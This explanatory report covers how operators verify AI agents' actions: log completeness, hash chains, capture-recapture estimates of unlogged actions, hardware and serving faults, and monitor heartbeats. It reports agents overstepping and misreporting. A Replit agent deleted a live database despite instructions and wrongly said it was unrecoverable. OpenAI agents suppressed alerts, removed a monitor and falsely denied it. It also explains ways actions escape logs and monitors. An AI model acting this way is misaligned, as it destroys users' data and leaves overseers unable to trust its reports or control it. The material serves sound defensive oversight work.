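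Comparing the workshop's tables before and after a task cannot reveal information that the agent sent out. Even a tool that only reads data can disclose information through its queries. Suppose the supplier's stock service accepts a note with each query, and the agent mentions in one that the workshop has $160 left to spend. The supplier now knows the workshop's budget, but the workshop's tables haven't changed. A monitor has to read the outgoing requests to catch this.

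Comparing snapshots from before and after a task cannot reveal a change that the agent made and then undid. Suppose the agent reduces an order for brake pads from 20 sets to 17 at 5.50 pm, the supplier collects the orders at 6 pm, and the agent restores the order to 20 sets at 6.10 pm. Snapshots from 5 pm and 7 pm both show 20 sets, but the supplier will deliver 17. A snapshot taken at 6 pm would reveal the reduction, as would a database history that keeps every value.

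The choice of tables and ignored fields also matters. Pysklo and colleagues leave out internal effects such as notifications, because the agent cannot observe them and they do not affect its score. This is reasonable for measuring task completion, but a company may care a great deal if an agent's edit sends 500 customers a false delivery notice.

In the benchmark, each run has its own copy of the environment, so every difference comes from that run. In the workshop's live database, mechanics and other staff make changes while the agent works. The manager would need a history that records which account made each change, or the comparison would flag ordinary work. If the agent's edit triggers an automatic rule that changes a repair's status, the history may list that change under a system account, and the manager would have to trace it back to the agent's edit.

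### A deleted live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database. Lemkin was using the agent to build an app and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this should never have been possible.

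Comparing the tables would have exposed the loss immediately, but only after the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but the restoration worked when he tried it. A penalty for lost options would have depended on the same kind of judgement about what the agent could reverse. In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones so that an agent's mistakes during development would not affect customers' data.

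## Actions that no log recorded

A monitor that reads a log can judge only the actions recorded in it. Comparing end states reveals only some of the unrecorded actions. Many operators protect their logs against tampering, which helps preserve the integrity of existing entries but doesn't ensure that every action has an entry.

### What a hash chain proves

The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry in the chain carries a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash. Suppose the workshop's log contains five orders, and an intruder changes the quantity in the second from 40 to 4. The second hash no longer matches its entry. If the intruder recalculates it, the third no longer matches, and so on. Recalculating all of them hides the change only if nobody else holds a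 copy of the original last hash.

Suppose the agent places another order between the second and the third, and the harness doesn't log it. The harness calculates each hash from the previous entry in the log, so the chain has no gap and all five entries still verify.

A crash can also remove the newest entries from a hash chain and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and adds each decision to a hash chain in a database. Shaw deliberately weakened the database so that it confirmed entries before writing them to disk, then crashed it in five runs. The database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. Every chain still verified, and the sequence numbers had no gaps because they came from the same database and disappeared with the entries.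 Shaw could count the losses because the clients kept their own list of the decisions they received.

In the normal version, the service answers only after the database has written the entry to disk, and it gives no decision if the write fails. No answered decision was missing in 70 runs, 65 of which included a fault such as a crash, a network failure or a full disk. Waiting for the write slows the service. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions per second, which is plenty for a workshop but may be too few for a company with thousands of agents. The chains also contained 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer, so an entry that permits a call doesn't prove that the call ran.

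Financial auditors check both that the recorded events happened, which they call "occurrence," and that the records include every event, which they call "completeness." *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies these terms to agents and proves that signatures and hash chains on an agent's own entries cannot establish completeness. If the agent takes an additional forbidden action and the harness leaves it out, every entry and every hash is the same as if the action had never happened.

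A claim that an agent always followed a rule is easier to refute than to confirm. One reliable record of a violation refutes it, but to confirm it, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any violation. Zhao constructed an example in which an agent's signed log contains three emails and the mail gateway's log contains four. Comparing the logs doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because the agent shares its account with people.

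In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness falsify its own log in 28 runs. In half of the runs, the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

The researchers also found gaps in the records that they had not planned. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, requests a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model. The rejected calls changed nothing, but anyone investigating what the model had tried to do would not find them. Such gaps were much rarer in the other harnesses.

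Dai and colleagues found both kinds of omission with a separate program that logged the traffic between harness and model, the processes that started and the files that changed. In a test on new records, comparing the two logs detected 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

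### How actions stay out of a log

Many systems send log entries in the background so that logging doesn't slow the agent down. If the connection fails for too long, the system stops trying to send the entries and they are lost. Shaw gives the example of Open Policy Agent, which checks requests against a company's rules. It keeps its decision records in memory before uploading them, and discards the oldest when the memory is full.

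A log can also miss actions that are part of a larger one. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a batch tool that runs a script of many operations in a single call. The agent took 85.6% of its 1,283 actions through this tool, and the logs contained one entry per script. Each entry included the script's text, but that may not be enough to reconstruct the actions. If the purchasing agent's script orders 20 of every part that is running low, the number of orders depends on the stock levels at that moment.

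Other actions never reach the point where logging happens. A gateway logs only the calls that go through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) ran 15 test actions under controls that checked every tool call, and eight still took effect unchecked.

### Missing actions and missing fields

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how complete a log is. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of the needed fields that the log keeps for each action it contains.

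Suppose the purchasing agent places ten orders, and eight appear in the log. Reconstructing an order requires the part, quantity, price and warehouse. Six entries have all four fields, and two have only the part. The coverage rate is 80%, and the fidelity is (6 × 100% + 2 × 25%) / 8, or about 81%. If the two incomplete entries were also missing, coverage would fall to 60% but fidelity would rise to 100%, so an operator needs both figures.

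A log can score 100% on both measures and still be useless for checking a particular rule. Suppose the manager must approve every order above $500, but the log has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues show that if no relevant entry contains a field that a rule requires, no one can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. The result is "undecidable" rather than compliance or a violation. The missing field also affects every other rule about approvals.

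The researchers call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition, which counts a rule as decidable only if the log contains every field the rule requires. That definition is stricter than necessary. If every order in a month cost less than $500, the log would show that the agent had complied, even without a field for approvals. But checking a $600 order would require that field.

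*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives further examples of what an investigator cannot determine from a log that records only which action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. Whether protected data left the company depends on the type of data and the destination. Whether a delegated permission was valid depends on its scope and on when someone granted or revoked it. The paper therefore adds fields for each question. An operator who discovers such a gap can add the field for future runs, but this doesn't restore what earlier entries left out.

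The coverage rate is harder to determine because it requires the total number of actions, including those missing from the log. Evaluators know this total in a test environment they control. A company with a deployed agent usually doesn't, but it may be able to estimate the total if it has more than one log.

### Estimating a hidden total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population from incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a new catch are marked.

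Suppose the harness's log contains 80 actions and the gateway's log contains 60, with 48 in both. Together they contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions. The harness's log has 48 of the gateway's 60 actions, or 80%. If it also has 80% of all actions, its 80 entries imply a total of 100:

total = (entries in log A × entries in log B) / entries in both = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

The estimate is that eight actions are in neither log.

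| | In the gateway's log | Not in the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the harness's log | 48 | 32 |
| Not in the harness's log | 12 | 8 (estimated) |

The estimate of eight also follows from the other three numbers, as 32 × 12 / 48. The calculation assumes that being in one log makes an action neither more nor less likely to be in the other. If the harness mostly logged orders and the gateway mostly logged emails, few actions would be in both logs, and the estimate would be too high.

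### When one outage affects both logs

The more dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions, and a network outage keeps 20 of them out of both logs. Of the other 80, the harness's log contains 60 and the gateway's log contains 40, with 30 in both. The estimate is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, which is the right total for the actions that could have appeared in a log but leaves out the 20 lost to the outage. If the agent had taken only 80 actions and there had been no outage, the logs could have contained the same entries, so no formula that uses only these two logs can give the right total in both cases.

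A record that doesn't depend on the network can help. Suppose the final state of the database and the mailbox reveals 60 of the agent's 100 actions, because later actions have overwritten or undone the rest. The two logs together contain 70 different actions, 42 of which the final state also reveals. Treating the combined logs as one list and the final state as the other gives an estimate of 70 × 60 / 42 = 100, the correct total.

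This estimate works only if the end state reveals the same share of unlogged actions as of logged ones. It revealed 18 of the 30 unlogged actions and 42 of the 70 logged ones, which is 60% of each. If it had revealed only nine of the unlogged actions, it would have revealed 51 actions in total, and the estimate would have been 70 × 51 / 42 = 85, although there were 100 actions.

### A live test

Theodoro tested this approach with real losses of log entries. Two processes that shared no counter replayed recorded agent sessions and sent their tool calls to the same service, one through a gateway and the other directly. The service kept a list, hidden from the estimator, of every action that changed something or sent data out.

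The estimator used the processes' own logs, the access logs on the receiving side, and a third record made up of the end state and outgoing messages. Each kind of log passed through its own relay, a program that forwards entries to storage. In the main test, Theodoro shut down both relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run lasted about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from all three records.

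The estimate treated the combined logs as one list and the end state as the other. Theodoro also calculated a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true total in 95% of runs. "Coverage" means the share of runs in which the interval contained the true total. The table compares the results with those of simpler methods on the 277 usable runs. The sequence gaps come from identification numbers on the surviving log entries.

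| Method | Runs in which the interval contained the true total | Median error, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs and the end state | 269 of 277 | 3.9 |
| Both logs without the end state | 10 of 277 | 50.7 |
| Gaps in sequence numbers | 34 of 277 | 14.3 |
| Distinct actions in any record | 2 of 277 | 22.0 |
| The agent's own log | 0 of 277 | 62.0 |

The improvement came from the end state because the same outage affected both logs. The logs alone might have worked better if the relays had failed at different times. The median interval was 32 actions wide, roughly a tenth of the total, so the method can estimate the size of a gap but cannot identify the missing actions.

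Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 because of technical problems, mostly late tool calls. If all 23 count as failures, the interval was right in 269 of 300 runs, or 89.7%. Theodoro had set a target in advance that the lower confidence limit for coverage be at least 90%. The limit was 94.4% for the 277 usable runs, which meets the target. Counting the exclusions as failures lowers the limit to 85.7%, and the result is then "not shown".

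The second calculation is probably too harsh. Many of the problems occurred when the laptop running the test went to sleep or was low on battery, and they also affected runs without any outage. Of the excluded runs, 20 had left a full record, and the interval contained the true total in 19 of them. Including these 20 runs brings the count to 288 of 300, but Theodoro chose that calculation only after seeing the main results.

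Each run drew 24 sessions from one of three pools of 72. Because runs shared sessions, the 277 results are not fully independent, and Theodoro could not determine how much this weakens the conclusion. All the results come from one rig, with one layout and one short outage per run, so they don't establish how often a deployed system loses log entries or how well the method would work on one.

### Failures without a warning

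Four earlier studies by Theodoro used recordings of live agents and simulated the loss of log entries. They compared the harness's trace, a gateway's log and the end state. The table shows coverage in a case with a problem and in a comparable case without it. Theodoro's target was 90%.

| Problem | Coverage with the problem | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries by their effect, in office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
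| Matching entries by their effect, in infrastructure tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A batch tool with one log entry per script | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| Logs losing all the entries of a batch together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| A fifth more loss among actions that the end state does not reveal | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

Matching entries by effect causes errors because an agent may do the same thing twice. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 40 oil filters on Tuesday and again on Thursday, and one log keeps only Tuesday's order while the other keeps only Thursday's. A program may match these two entries and overstate the overlap. Giving each action the same identifier in both logs prevents this, provided the identifiers are reliable. When Theodoro duplicated 5% of the entries in all three records, coverage fell to 9.4%.

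An operator could not reliably tell from the estimate that it was wrong. When loss was a fifth higher among actions that the end state does not reveal, the intervals were barely wider than normal, although more than four in five missed the true total. The intervals became wide enough for an operator to notice only when the difference in loss was much larger. With the batch tool, the estimator still reported missing actions in 99.5% of cases, so a report of missing actions is no evidence that the estimate includes all of them.

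Theodoro found a partial remedy for losses in blocks, which is to widen the interval when the pattern of missing entries varies strongly between sessions. The live test also used this remedy. In a repeat of the office simulation, it raised coverage from 56.6% to 95.2% and made the intervals at least two and a half times as wide. It did not help enough when all three records of a session shared the same loss rate.

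### Six conditions for relying on the count

Since the result doesn't reveal its own errors, an operator has to examine how the logs work before using the method. Theodoro gives six conditions:

1. No trusted counter of all the actions is available. Where one exists, the operator can read the total from it.
2. Entries for the same action can be matched exactly across logs, ideally with an identifier that the model cannot change.
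3. At least two logs contain a separate entry for every action on every route, including each operation in a script, and neither loses a whole batch at once.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others, such as the end state alongside two logs.
5. That record reveals the same share of the actions the logs lost together as of all other actions.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

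The live test met all six conditions at once, so it doesn't show what happens when only one fails. The evidence for most of the conditions comes from the simulations. The method assumes the first condition, and the live test itself shows how important the fourth is.

The fifth condition is especially hard to check because it concerns actions that the logs don't contain. It held on average in the live test, where the end state revealed 59.6% of the actions missing from both logs and 60.4% of the rest. The end state revealed only 44.1% of the actions from the first fifth of a session, compared with 80.7% from the last fifth, because later actions often overwrite earlier ones. The overall rates were similar because the sessions began at different times, so an outage hit some near the start and others near the end.

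The workshop has one agent and one session a day. A morning outage would mainly remove early actions, which the end state is least likely to reveal. Theodoro calculates that if an outage removed the first fifth of every session, the estimate would be too low by about 32% of the number of actions lost, or about six actions if 20 were lost.

### When a sequence counter does better

A sequence counter numbers actions in order as they pass a certain point, such as a gateway. The last number is the total, so an auditor who can read a trusted counter directly can calculate how many log entries are missing instead of estimating. If the counter is at 100 and the log has 92 entries, eight are missing.

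Often the numbers survive only on the log entries. Gaps in the numbers then show that entries are missing from the middle of the log, but not from the end. If the last surviving entry is number 97, readers can't tell from the log whether there was a number 98. Theodoro compared a counter of this kind, with a correction for entries lost at the end, with capture-recapture using three records. Theodoro simulated the losses again for this comparison, so two of the figures differ slightly from those above.

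| Type of loss | Coverage with the counter | Coverage with capture-recapture |
|---|---|---|
| Entries lost one at a time | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| A fifth more loss among actions that the end state does not reveal | 95.2% | 25.4% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 actions | 0% | 57.4% |
| One loss rate shared by all records of a session | 48.0% | 19.4% |
| 5% of actions bypass the gateway | 0.2% | 92.6% |

The counter works better than capture-recapture when every action goes through the gateway and entries disappear independently. Its intervals were about a third narrower under those conditions. It also worked when losses were concentrated among actions that the end state does not reveal, because it doesn't use the end state. But an action that bypasses the gateway gets no number, so it leaves no gap, though other records may still contain it. Neither method was reliable when all records of a session shared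 a loss rate.

A counter must also survive the failures that remove log entries, unlike the numbers in Shaw's database. The workshop could number its orders and have the supplier keep the highest number it has received. If the supplier's highest number is 41 and the workshop's log ends at 40 after a crash, the log is missing at least one entry.

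## Faults in the hardware, the software that runs the model, and the monitor

A check, like the sequence numbers in Shaw's database, can fail together with the work it checks if both depend on the same processor or software.

Suppose the harness calculates the cost of 40 oil filters at $6 each, and a defective processor returns $24 instead of $240. The budget check repeats the multiplication on the same processor and gets $24 again, so the order passes. The log contains the quantity and the price, so anyone can find this error by multiplying them on another machine. Errors inside a language model are harder to trace because the model performs billions of calculations for each reply, and an ordinary log keeps none of the intermediate results.

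### Processors that compute wrongly

"Silent data corruption" is a wrong result from hardware that gives no error signal. Two papers drew attention to it in large data centres in 2021. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), from Facebook (now Meta), describes faults that a processor's own error reporting does not catch. The faults first appear as problems in applications, and engineers can need months to find the cause. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), from Google, reports a few faulty cores (computing units within a processor) per several thousand machines.

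According to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), at least ten times as many defective chips get past factory tests as the industry's targets allow. This applies to every type of computing chip in data centres.

Training a large language model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so even rare defects matter. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption, or about one every nine days, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure includes only errors that somebody noticed, so the true number may be higher.

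Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for producing wrong results. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. They arranged the calculations so that healthy servers always gave identical results, which meant any difference came from the hardware.

Developers usually follow training through the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly the same on faulty and healthy servers, even as the models' weights drifted apart. The drift may do little harm. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as those from the healthy server. But on one task, the loss on one faulty server jumped near the end of the run, and the resulting model answered no questions correctly, while the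 healthy server's model scored 90.8%.

Measuring the errors more often also made them rarer. One server made errors very infrequently over 4,000 training steps when the researchers compared results after each part of the calculation, but it made errors at every step when they compared only once per step. They think the frequent comparisons reduced the load on the chips, and some defects appear only under heavy load. Passing a test under light load is therefore weak evidence that a machine is sound. Old test results can also be misleading, since some of the 15 servers had passed the provider's tests before they were used for training.

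Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, flipped bits in two small models during training to find out which errors last. Some of the most damaging errors in calculating a model's output were in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier word. These errors changed the loss only modestly at first but left the largest deviations at the end. Several other kinds of error caused bigger initial jumps, which later training mostly evened out. An alarm that responds to sudden jumps in the loss would therefore miss some lasting errors, even though it would catch many that fade.

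These measurements all concern training, where an error can become part of the model. In a finished model, a fault can change a reply without changing the stored weights, and an agent bases its next steps on that reply. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier research mostly covered finished models, but it commonly relied on simulated faults, which may differ from those in real hardware.

### Repeating a computation

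An operator can look for such errors by running a calculation twice and comparing the results. Whether the results differ depends on the fault and on where the second run takes place. The table assumes that the second chip has no defect of its own.

| Fault | Repeat on the same chip | Repeat on another chip of the same design | Repeat on a chip of a different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing error, for example from radiation | Results differ | Results differ | Results differ |
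| Permanent defect in one chip | Results may match | Results differ | Results differ |
| Error in the design itself | Results match | Results match | Results differ |

Xia and colleagues' software calculates the queries and keys twice from the same inputs and raises an alarm if short fingerprints of the results differ. Together with the researchers' other protections, this adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. The check relies on a passing error not affecting both runs identically. A chip with a permanent defect could make the same error twice, and the fingerprints would match.

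In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) test a method that checks for suspicious changes to a model's weights and, if it finds any, recomputes the latest training step. This limited the damage from silent data corruption in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But if a permanent defect caused the error, recomputing the step on the same chip could reproduce it.

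*Cores that don't count* gives an extreme example of a repeatable defect. One core encrypted data wrongly, but its decryption exactly reversed the mistake. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on that core would always pass, because it got the original file back. Decrypting the same encrypted file on any other core produced gibberish.

*SiliFuzz* (2021) describes a system that finds defects by running the same tests on cores in many machines and comparing the results. The paper distinguishes electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips, from logic bugs, which belong to a processor's design. If every machine has the same logic bug, they all return the same wrong answer. Finding the bug then requires comparing that answer with one from a different processor design or one known in advance.

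Checking results on a second chip of a different design is difficult because the two chips may round numbers differently even when both are healthy. Requiring an exact match then causes false alarms, but allowing small differences also lets small errors through. Ma and colleagues could require an exact match only because their servers ran the same instructions in the same order.

When two chips give different results, the operator also cannot tell from that alone which one is wrong. The operator can repeat the calculation on a third chip or run one with a known result, as the cloud provider does when it tests its servers with a short training run. The comparison can also give a wrong result if it runs on the faulty chip, so Ma and colleagues always ran it on the healthy server.

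Duplicating all the work would double the computation. Ma and colleagues tried checksums, which test a matrix multiplication without repeating it, but these did not detect errors reliably. They suggest adding one spare worker to a training run to repeat a different worker's calculation at each step. With 100 workers, this adds about 1% to the hardware and checks each worker once every 100 steps on average. It would soon find a chip that errs constantly, but could easily miss one that errs only occasionally.

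### Faults in the software that serves a model

Between the chips and the harness is the serving software, which sends each request to a server, runs the model and selects the words of the reply. In August and early September 2025, three faults in this layer made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
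- A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong. Some users who asked a question in English received a reply with Thai or Chinese characters in it.
- A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, affected a fast method for finding the most probable next words. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable word.

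The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because its effects changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug, and Anthropic removed it because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem. The code that demonstrated the bug on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors, so running it on a different kind of chip exposed the error. Another TPU with the same compiler could have produced the same error.

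The routing error shows how one fault can affect both an agent's work and its review of that work. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. If a user asked the model to check its answer, the same misconfigured server probably handled the check. The conversation did not record which server had answered, so the model had no direct evidence of the fault.

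Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers made spot checks, and it released changes to a small group first. The company says these safeguards did not expose the three faults because the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It adds that the faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred.

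Noise can hide a rare fault. Suppose an evaluation has 500 questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points from one set of questions to another. If the routing error affects 0.8% of requests, it affects about four of the questions. Even if it made the model get all four wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 points. If none of the evaluation's requests pass through the faulty routing, the fault would not change the score.

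Users' complaints slowly revealed the problem. They began in early August, but Anthropic could not then distinguish them from normal variation, and they did not lead to an investigation until late August. Even when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. It corrected the routing on 4 September, almost a month after the error began, and later extended the fix to other platforms.

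The stray characters, at least, were visible in the output, and a simple rule could have flagged many of them, but no one checked for them. Anthropic has since added tests for such characters. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers and replaced the fast method with an exact one.

### A monitor that has stopped

The monitor is also software and can fail while the agent keeps working. Suppose a program reads the workshop's log every afternoon and emails the manager only if it finds a problem. If the program crashes on Monday, the manager gets no email on Tuesday, just as on a day without problems. The manager may also get no email if the program reads an old copy of the log, or if it finds a problem but the mail server rejects its message.

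A lack of alerts can also mean that the monitor never covered the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use the company's models, divides requests into three groups. OpenAI monitors the first group and can automatically stop a conversation. It monitors the second and can send alerts, but does not stop conversations automatically. This system does not cover the third group, requests made through an older interface, although other safety checks still apply. A company that receives no alerts therefore must know which group its agent's requests belong to. OpenAI warns that even in the covered groups, an action may be complete before monitoring identifies a concern.

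In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks. Méndez (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, that the first agent suppressed security alerts on 3 October because it treated an earlier instruction about messages as covering them too. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor during a routine task and then incorrectly claimed that it had not. OpenAI did not classify the incidents among its most severe.

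According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The two incidents cannot settle this, because an agent that misreads an instruction and one that looks for an excuse may take the same action and give the same reason. In either case, the false denial in the second incident shows that an operator cannot rely on asking an agent whether its monitor is still on.

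AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also found several cases in which agents started software with monitoring switched off. The company said it was making monitoring harder for its models to disable.

### Heartbeats and planted failures

An operator can detect that a monitor has stopped reporting by using a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends at fixed times even when it has found nothing. If a message does not arrive, the receiver raises an alarm. The receiver has to run on a different machine, with its own power and network connection if possible, or one outage could stop both programs.

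A program may keep sending a "running" heartbeat after the part that reads the log has frozen. The workshop's monitor should therefore send its heartbeat only after it finishes a check, and include the number of entries it read and the time of the last one. If the gateway counted 160 calls that day and the monitor read 140, something is wrong even though the message arrived on time. The agent must not be able to forge these messages, so the monitor can sign them with a key that the agent cannot read.

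Even a good heartbeat doesn't prove that an alarm would reach anyone. To check this, the operator can plant a test failure, a method planners can also use to test a whole deployment. The workshop could order 4,000 oil filters in a test account that the supplier never collects from. This is far above the harness's 500-unit limit, so a working monitor should always flag it. A subtler error would be a poor test, because if the monitor normally catches only 75% of such errors, it will miss one test in four even when it is working as usual.

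The test alarm should go to the manager who receives real alarms, by the same route. If it went to the programmer who wrote the monitor, the test could succeed every week while the manager's address was out of date. The manager may not notice that an alarm is missing if nobody told them to expect it, so a separate timer has to record when the test took place and contact someone by another route, such as a phone call, if the manager has not confirmed the alarm in time. The manager also needs a way to tell afterwards that the alarm was a test, so that nobody calls the supplier about it.

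The incidents at OpenAI illustrate why an operator may need both heartbeats and planted failures. If a monitor keeps running while something suppresses its alerts, its heartbeats may still arrive, but a planted failure would produce no alarm. If an agent removes the monitor, the heartbeats stop. If software starts without a monitor, no heartbeat is ever sent, so the receiver cannot detect one stopping. To catch this case, the receiver needs a list of every running agent, from a source the agents do not control, and must check for a heartbeat from each.

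The interval between heartbeats limits how long a failure can last unnoticed. If the monitor sends a heartbeat every hour and the receiver waits until two are missed, a monitor that stops just after sending one can be down for two hours before anyone knows. The workshop's supplier collects orders at 6 pm, so the last heartbeat before then should be due early enough that, if it doesn't arrive, the manager still has time to check the day's orders by hand or hold them back.

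## Evidence the system has but its checks do not use

A monitor can run without interruption on a complete log and still miss a failure recorded in it. For example, the workshop received 40 packs of oil filters instead of 40 filters because no check read the pack size. Catching this kind of failure requires a new check, but if the system has no evidence of a failure, it needs a new source of evidence. An operator who confuses the two problems may add a source for evidence the system already has, or keep rewriting checks that can't detect the failure.

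### Programs that fail without an alarm

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents' own checks overlook such evidence. In their experiments, an agent writes an ordinary program that does a task without calling a model at every step. The agent runs the program, studies its failures and revises it, keeping a new version only if it does the task better. The finished program then runs alone, and the agent repairs it only if something raises an alarm.

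The experiments covered five domains, including the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo and the survival game Craftax. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers as traffic changes. In AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, it compiles a daily report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the programs for the main results, and agents built on six other models repeated parts of the study.

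Some program formats require the agent to list the assumptions behind its rules and write a check for each. At every step, each check confirms its assumption, contradicts it, or gives no verdict. In most domains, the program raises an alarm once an assumption has been contradicted at least three times and more often than it has been confirmed.

The researchers then froze the programs and changed their environments. One change made new servers take 15 minutes to start instead of three. Separate sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results wrote all but nine of the changes. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance over ten games or days. A detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those games or days.

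For comparison, the researchers ran two detectors from outside the program on the same records. One, the outcome rule, raises an alarm when the number of successes, such as rescued divers, falls below half of the program's usual average. The other, the general monitor, learns the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when any statistic leaves its range. The table gives the share of failures that each detector missed for Codex's programs.

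| Domain | Failures | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Other models did no better. Checks by six missed 65% of failures in service autoscaling, and checks by three open-weight models missed 82% in AppWorld.

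The exact percentages are uncertain because the failures come from few programs and few kinds of change. When the researchers pooled all the standard programs and accounted for this uncertainty, only AppWorld's miss rate was clearly above one half. The outcome rule and the general monitor also had an advantage because they could compare each run with 20 normal ones.

In one Seaquest program, a correct check missed a total failure. The program steers a submarine to pick up divers, and the check tests whether the number of divers on board rises when the submarine reaches one. The researchers made the divers swim away from the submarine. It never reached a diver again, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero, yet the program's checks raised no alarm in any of the ten games. The records showed that the number of divers on board had stopped changing, and the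 general monitor raised an alarm in all ten.

To test whether gaps like this explained the other misses, the researchers kept the programs fixed and added checks on more statistics from the same records. With 32 statistics chosen at random, the misses fell to 4% in Seaquest and service autoscaling and to 15% in Kangaroo. Adding statistics unrelated to the change made almost no difference. The extra statistics came from the general monitor's list, so the experiment shows that the records contained the evidence but does not show that an agent would have known which statistics to check.

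Even the existing checks produced more information than the alarm rule used. In Seaquest, a rule based on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of failures. Adding unusual numbers of confirmations reduced this to 15%, with false alarms in about 4% of unchanged games. The researchers chose these settings on the same data, so the figures are optimistic, but the idea is easy to apply. For example, if a check normally returns 50 verdicts a day and suddenly returns none, that is worth investigating.

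### The cost of a sensitive monitor

The general monitor detects change, whether or not the change does harm. In Seaquest, Kangaroo and service autoscaling, it raised an alarm in at most 3% of runs where the environment had not changed. When the environment had changed but the program still worked, it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases, compared with at most 11% for the outcome rule. It was useless in Craftax, where it raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days.

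Whether those extra alarms are acceptable depends on what each one costs. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments of the autoscaling programs, including deployments where the program coped with the change. The programs delivered 63% of their normal output without any repair, 74% when their own checks called the agent, and 89% when the general monitor did. The general monitor called the agent in 83% of deployments, compared with 42% for the programs' own checks, but it was still the better choice as long as a repair session cost less than 3.7 days of output.

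An alarm helps an agent only if the agent can fix the problem. Codex usually could, even without any hint about what had changed. It repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, rarely repaired their autoscaling programs, so better alarms helped them little.

### Telling the agent what the checks are for

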